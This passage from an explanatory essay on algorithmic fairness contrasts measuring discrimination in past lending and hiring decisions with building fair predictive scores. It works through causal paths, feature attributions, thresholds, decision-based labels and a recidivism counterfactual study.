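Changing an applicant's religion never changes the model's output, and this would be true however hostile the officers had been. But the model partly uses region in place of religion. Because most northerners belong to the minority, it lowers a northerner's chance by about 16 points, while the officers lowered it by ten. In this way, the model keeps nearly four points of the officers' ten-point penalty for religion.

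Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, call such a change in the influence of a related input *induced discrimination*. They found that leading methods for training fair models can cause it, and they propose removing the protected attribute's influence while preserving that of the other inputs. The consultant could do this by fitting the model with religion included and then averaging its prediction over the two religions. Region would keep its weight of ten points, and the disparity would be −14. That would help the manager build a score, but the regulator still wouldn't know how the officers had treated religion.

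The regulator's test is more informative if the model includes religion. With enough data and a flexible model, changing religion would lower the predicted chance by ten points. But this is the same comparison of similar cases that she could have made directly, so it depends on the same assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced the officers and differed between the groups. The model can also add errors, for example if the software drops inputs with small effects.

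*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) shows how much can depend on the model. Joshi fitted four models of reoffending to data from the US National Institute of Justice, changed each person's recorded race, and counted the predictions that changed among 10,949 white and 14,801 black people.

| Model | White to black: lower risk | White to black: higher risk | Black to white: lower risk | Black to white: higher risk |
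|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13 | 15 | 27 | 14 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 265 | 0 | 0 | 354 |
| Random forest | 136 | 153 | 208 | 184 |
| Gradient boosting | 230 | 48 | 84 | 355 |

In two of the models, being recorded as black lowered the predicted risk when everything else was held constant. Joshi suggests that these two models may show "reverse discrimination". The other two models showed no clear pattern. But without holding other factors constant, the gradient-boosting model predicted no reoffending for a smaller share of black people (36%) than of white people (41%).

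These counts measure how four models respond to one input. They aren't evidence about judges or parole boards, because the models learned from reoffending rather than from officials' decisions. They also don't describe a tool that courts use, since Joshi fitted the models for the study. Nor do they show how race affects reoffending. The four models gave different answers from the same records, which is a warning sign because a conclusion that depends on the choice of algorithm reflects the algorithms.

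### What feature attributions measure

Auditors often explain a model with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the model's inputs. If the model is a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A program that copies the officers' equation gives steady income a weight of 40. Since 60% of applicants have a steady income, having one contributes 40 × (1 − 0.6) = 16 points and not having one contributes 40 × (0 − 0.6) = −24 points.

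Researchers have applied the same idea to the gap between groups. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out that dividing a model's disparity among features ignores possible causal links between them. Suppose growing up in the north also lowered the chance of a steady income by ten points. The attribution to income would then be 10.4 points, of which eight come from religion's influence on income and 2.4 from region's, but the attribution doesn't separate the two. The overview describes an alternative that divides the disparity among causal paths, but it requires a causal diagram.

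The answer also depends on how the software fills in an input that it temporarily leaves out. It can draw the value at random from the whole population (the interventional version) or from people who resemble the applicant in other respects (the observational version). *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose. For the imitation without religion, the interventional version gives religion no credit because the formula doesn't use it. The observational version can give religion some credit because religion helps to predict income and region. It would do so even if the officers had ignored religion, so neither version measures how the officers treated religion.

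Attributions can still reveal group differences in a deployed model that don't show up in its approval rates. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so that the effects cancel in the predictions. Ferrara proposes training a second program to predict each person's group from the attributions alone. If the program does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

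That conclusion relies on a broad definition of treatment that includes indirect influence. If a program uses only income, and its attribution is positive for 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority, the second program could guess religion correctly 60% of the time. A court hearing a disparate-treatment claim would want to know whether the program used religion, and this test can't distinguish the use of religion from an ordinary difference in incomes.

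### From a score to a decision

A finding about a score may not hold for the decisions that people base on it. The employer in *Mind the Gap* had hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones, and a cut-off at one half turned that difference into a rule that accepted every man and no woman. To trace the change, Plecko and Bareinboim define the *margin complement*

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

where S is the score, t is the cut-off, and 1(S ≥ t) equals 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. M is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for every man and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for every woman. The gap of 100 points therefore consists of two points from the score and 98 from the cut-off.

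The employer gains very little accuracy in return. The cut-off reproduces 51% of past decisions. A lottery that accepted each applicant with a probability equal to their score would reproduce 50.02% of them on average and keep the gap at two points.

Because a thresholded prediction is the sum of S and M, Plecko and Bareinboim can split each causal path's effect into a part from the score and a part that the cut-off adds. To see why the split matters in the lender's model, suppose a program estimates each applicant's chance of approval under the officers' equation and then approves everyone above a cut-off. The table gives each part of the disparity, in percentage points.

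| Part of the disparity | In the score | With a cut-off of 50% | With a cut-off of 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −10 | 0 | −40 |
| Indirect | −8 | −20 | −20 |
| Spurious | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −24 | −20 | −60 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the program approves everyone who has a steady income and nobody else. The total gap hardly changes, but religion and region no longer have any effect of their own, so the whole gap comes through income. With a cut-off of 65%, the program also refuses minority applicants from the north who have a steady income, because their score is 60%. It approves 10% of the minority and 70% of the majority. An auditor who examined only the scores would report a direct effect of ten percentage points in both cases.

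This raises the question of whether a court that accepts the use of income as a business necessity accepts only the eight points that were already in the score or all 20. Plecko and Bareinboim call the narrower permission *weak* business necessity and the wider one *strong*. The weak version lets a system carry over a difference that exists in the predicted variable but does not let the cut-off add to it.

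When they applied the method to the COMPAS data from Broward County, the direct effect of race on recorded reoffending was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but its direct effect on the company's score was significant. Applying a cut-off at 50% then contributed markedly to the disparity along all three paths. As in Nabi and Shpitser's analysis, missing inputs could account for some of the direct effect on the score. The effect of the cut-off is a good reason to measure disparity in the past decisions, in the score and in the new decisions.

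### Training on decisions as though they were outcomes

Suppose the lender's repayment files are incomplete, so the consultant trains a score on the officers' approvals and labels the column "creditworthy". The score will estimate D. It will mark applicants down for belonging to the minority and for growing up in the north, although neither affects repayment. If a designer then removes the influence of religion, the score will still penalise northerners, because no fairness condition about religion would correct the officers' other mistakes.

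The usual accuracy tests won't reveal the problem, since the score may predict the label very well. Some fairness tests won't either. A common one requires equal error rates in both groups. A program that reproduced every one of the officers' decisions would make no errors in either group, so it would pass with the whole 24-point disparity intact. Traag and Waltman argue more generally that if the recorded variable is unfair, equal error rates reproduce the unfairness, and correcting it requires unequal error rates. A researcher can check a fairness metric by adding a known bias to a dataset, as *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) did with six metrics.

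A simpler check is to ask who produced the label and whether refused applicants have one. The lender can't know whether people it refused would have repaid, so a label column with an entry for every applicant must contain decisions or estimates. The New York mortgage study made a related mistake when it inferred credit scores from lenders' decisions.

Researchers can confuse the two tasks through how they define equal creditworthiness. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) compare a credit model's feature attributions for an applicant and for a matched applicant from another group. They match on finances and on the label, because they consider two people with the same label equally creditworthy. But their example of a label is loan approval, which is a lender's decision. If loan officers held minority applicants to a higher standard, an approved minority applicant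 would tend to be more creditworthy than her match. Popoola and Sheppard don't claim that their pairs are valid causal counterfactuals, and they acknowledge that lenders observe repayment only for approved applicants. Their method can show that a model's attributions differ between matched people, but the differences may reflect how past lenders chose their borrowers.

Tang and colleagues conclude more broadly that accuracy, which people often say must be traded off against fairness, is worth pursuing only if the recorded variable is itself free of discrimination. When a designer trains a predictor on the officers' approvals, part of any "lost accuracy" is a failure to copy the officers' treatment of religion.

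The best remedy is to collect repayment data. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and record whether they repay. If the lender has only the officers' decisions, the manager needs the regulator's measurement, because she can't remove the officers' response to religion without knowing how large it was.

### Does measurement have to come first?

Khademi and colleagues call robust detection of discrimination "a necessary prerequisite" for building predictors that are provably free of it. Plečko and Bareinboim also put detection first, because fair prediction usually requires a measure of discrimination. Kusner and colleagues, however, build a predictor without examining how people made past decisions.

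Part of this disagreement arises because "measure" can mean either defining a quantity or computing its value for a particular process. Plečko and Bareinboim are right that a designer who wants to keep the direct effect of religion on her score near zero needs the formula for a direct effect. But she doesn't need to know that the formula gives −10 for the officers, so it doesn't follow that someone must first investigate the old process.

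The designer of the score based on test results didn't need the investigation, because the recorded test score was all she needed to predict who would repay. But if the officers also used something they didn't record, she has to know how they selected borrowers before she can trust her Y. Suppose they approved minority applicants only with a guarantor, and loans with a guarantor have a repayment rate of 90%, against 75% for the rest. The records would show minority borrowers repaying 90% of the time. A score trained on those records would predict the same rate for new minority applicants without a guarantor, when only about 75% of them would repay.

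She also needs a measurement when D is the only label she has, or when someone asks whether the new score is an improvement. A score that leads to a 16-point disparity may be an improvement for a lender whose officers produced a 24-point disparity, but not for one whose officers produced a 10-point disparity.

Plečko and Bareinboim also object that counterfactual fairness requires too much knowledge. As with the coin-tossing lender, an investigator can't tell from records whether a different attribute would have changed an individual's outcome, and so would need the full equations. They write that getting these equations would take "reading the intentions and minds of decision-makers" or access to company secrets.

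This is a strong objection to using counterfactual fairness for measurement. It is weaker against a designer, who knows the equation for her own score and doesn't have to discover the officers' equation. She still has to defend her equations for the inputs, such as the one that connects religion to test scores, and those can be just as hard to confirm.

The same criterion can also miss a bonus that a regulator with a treatment claim would want to know about. If an employer adds a bonus for one group that exactly cancels a penalty through another variable, the total effect on each person is zero. A designer may create such a cancellation on purpose, as when the counterfactually fair predictor adjusts test scores by religion.

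### When a finding doesn't say what to build

Tang and colleagues concede that detecting discrimination in data "does not easily translate into possible ways to perform correction". Of the lender's 24 points, the ten direct ones would disappear if the officers couldn't learn an applicant's religion, and the six through region would disappear if the northern branch had as much to lend. Neither change requires building a score. The eight points through income start with local employers. The lender can stop giving weight to income, but then it will approve more people who don't repay, and minority workers will still earn less. A manager who does build a score must still choose which fairness condition it should meet, and the number of direct points doesn't determine that choice.

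A remedy aimed at the wrong causal link can do harm. Traag and Waltman imagine a society where women do an unfair share of childcare and employers are less likely to hire people who do a lot of it. They assume for the example that the employers' preference is justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of women and 20% of men do a lot of childcare, and that an employer hires 30% of these carers and 60% of everyone else, whether they are men or women. The employer then hires 42% of women and 54% of men. A policy against sex discrimination in hiring would not change these rates, because the employer already treats men and women with the same childcare load alike.

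A quota could close the gap by raising every woman's chance of being hired and lowering every man's until the employer hires 48% of each. Men who do a lot of childcare would then find it even harder to get work, as their chance would fall from 30% to 27%. Women who don't do a lot of childcare would see theirs rise from 60% to 69%. Traag and Waltman still think a quota may be one of the few options left when the original injustice lies in the past and nobody can undo it.

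In 2018, Chelsea Barabas and colleagues argued that the debate over risk assessment in criminal justice should move from predicting crime to finding interventions that reduce it. In their view, neither auditing a judge nor building a fairer risk score addresses the more important question of what would help a defendant stay out of trouble. For example, a court can't learn from a score that predicts missed hearings whether text-message reminders or free transport would prevent them.

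They are right that neither task answers that question. The best evidence would come from trying a reform, ideally with a randomised trial. But someone has to choose which reforms to try, and knowing that six of the lender's points come from one branch's budget is a good place to start. The lender will also keep deciding who gets a loan while it tries them, so it needs a rule for those decisions, and a badly built score could undo the reforms' gains.

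Barabas and colleagues' objection is also weaker when the aim is to correct a past wrong. Tang and colleagues borrow Aristotle's distinction between corrective justice, which concerns what a wrongdoer owes a victim, and distributive justice, which concerns how to share goods such as loans. They observe that most research on fair algorithms pursues distributive justice. A minority applicant whom the officers refused five years ago because of her religion has a corrective claim. She needs evidence of how the officers decided, and neither a fairer score nor a successful reform would provide it.
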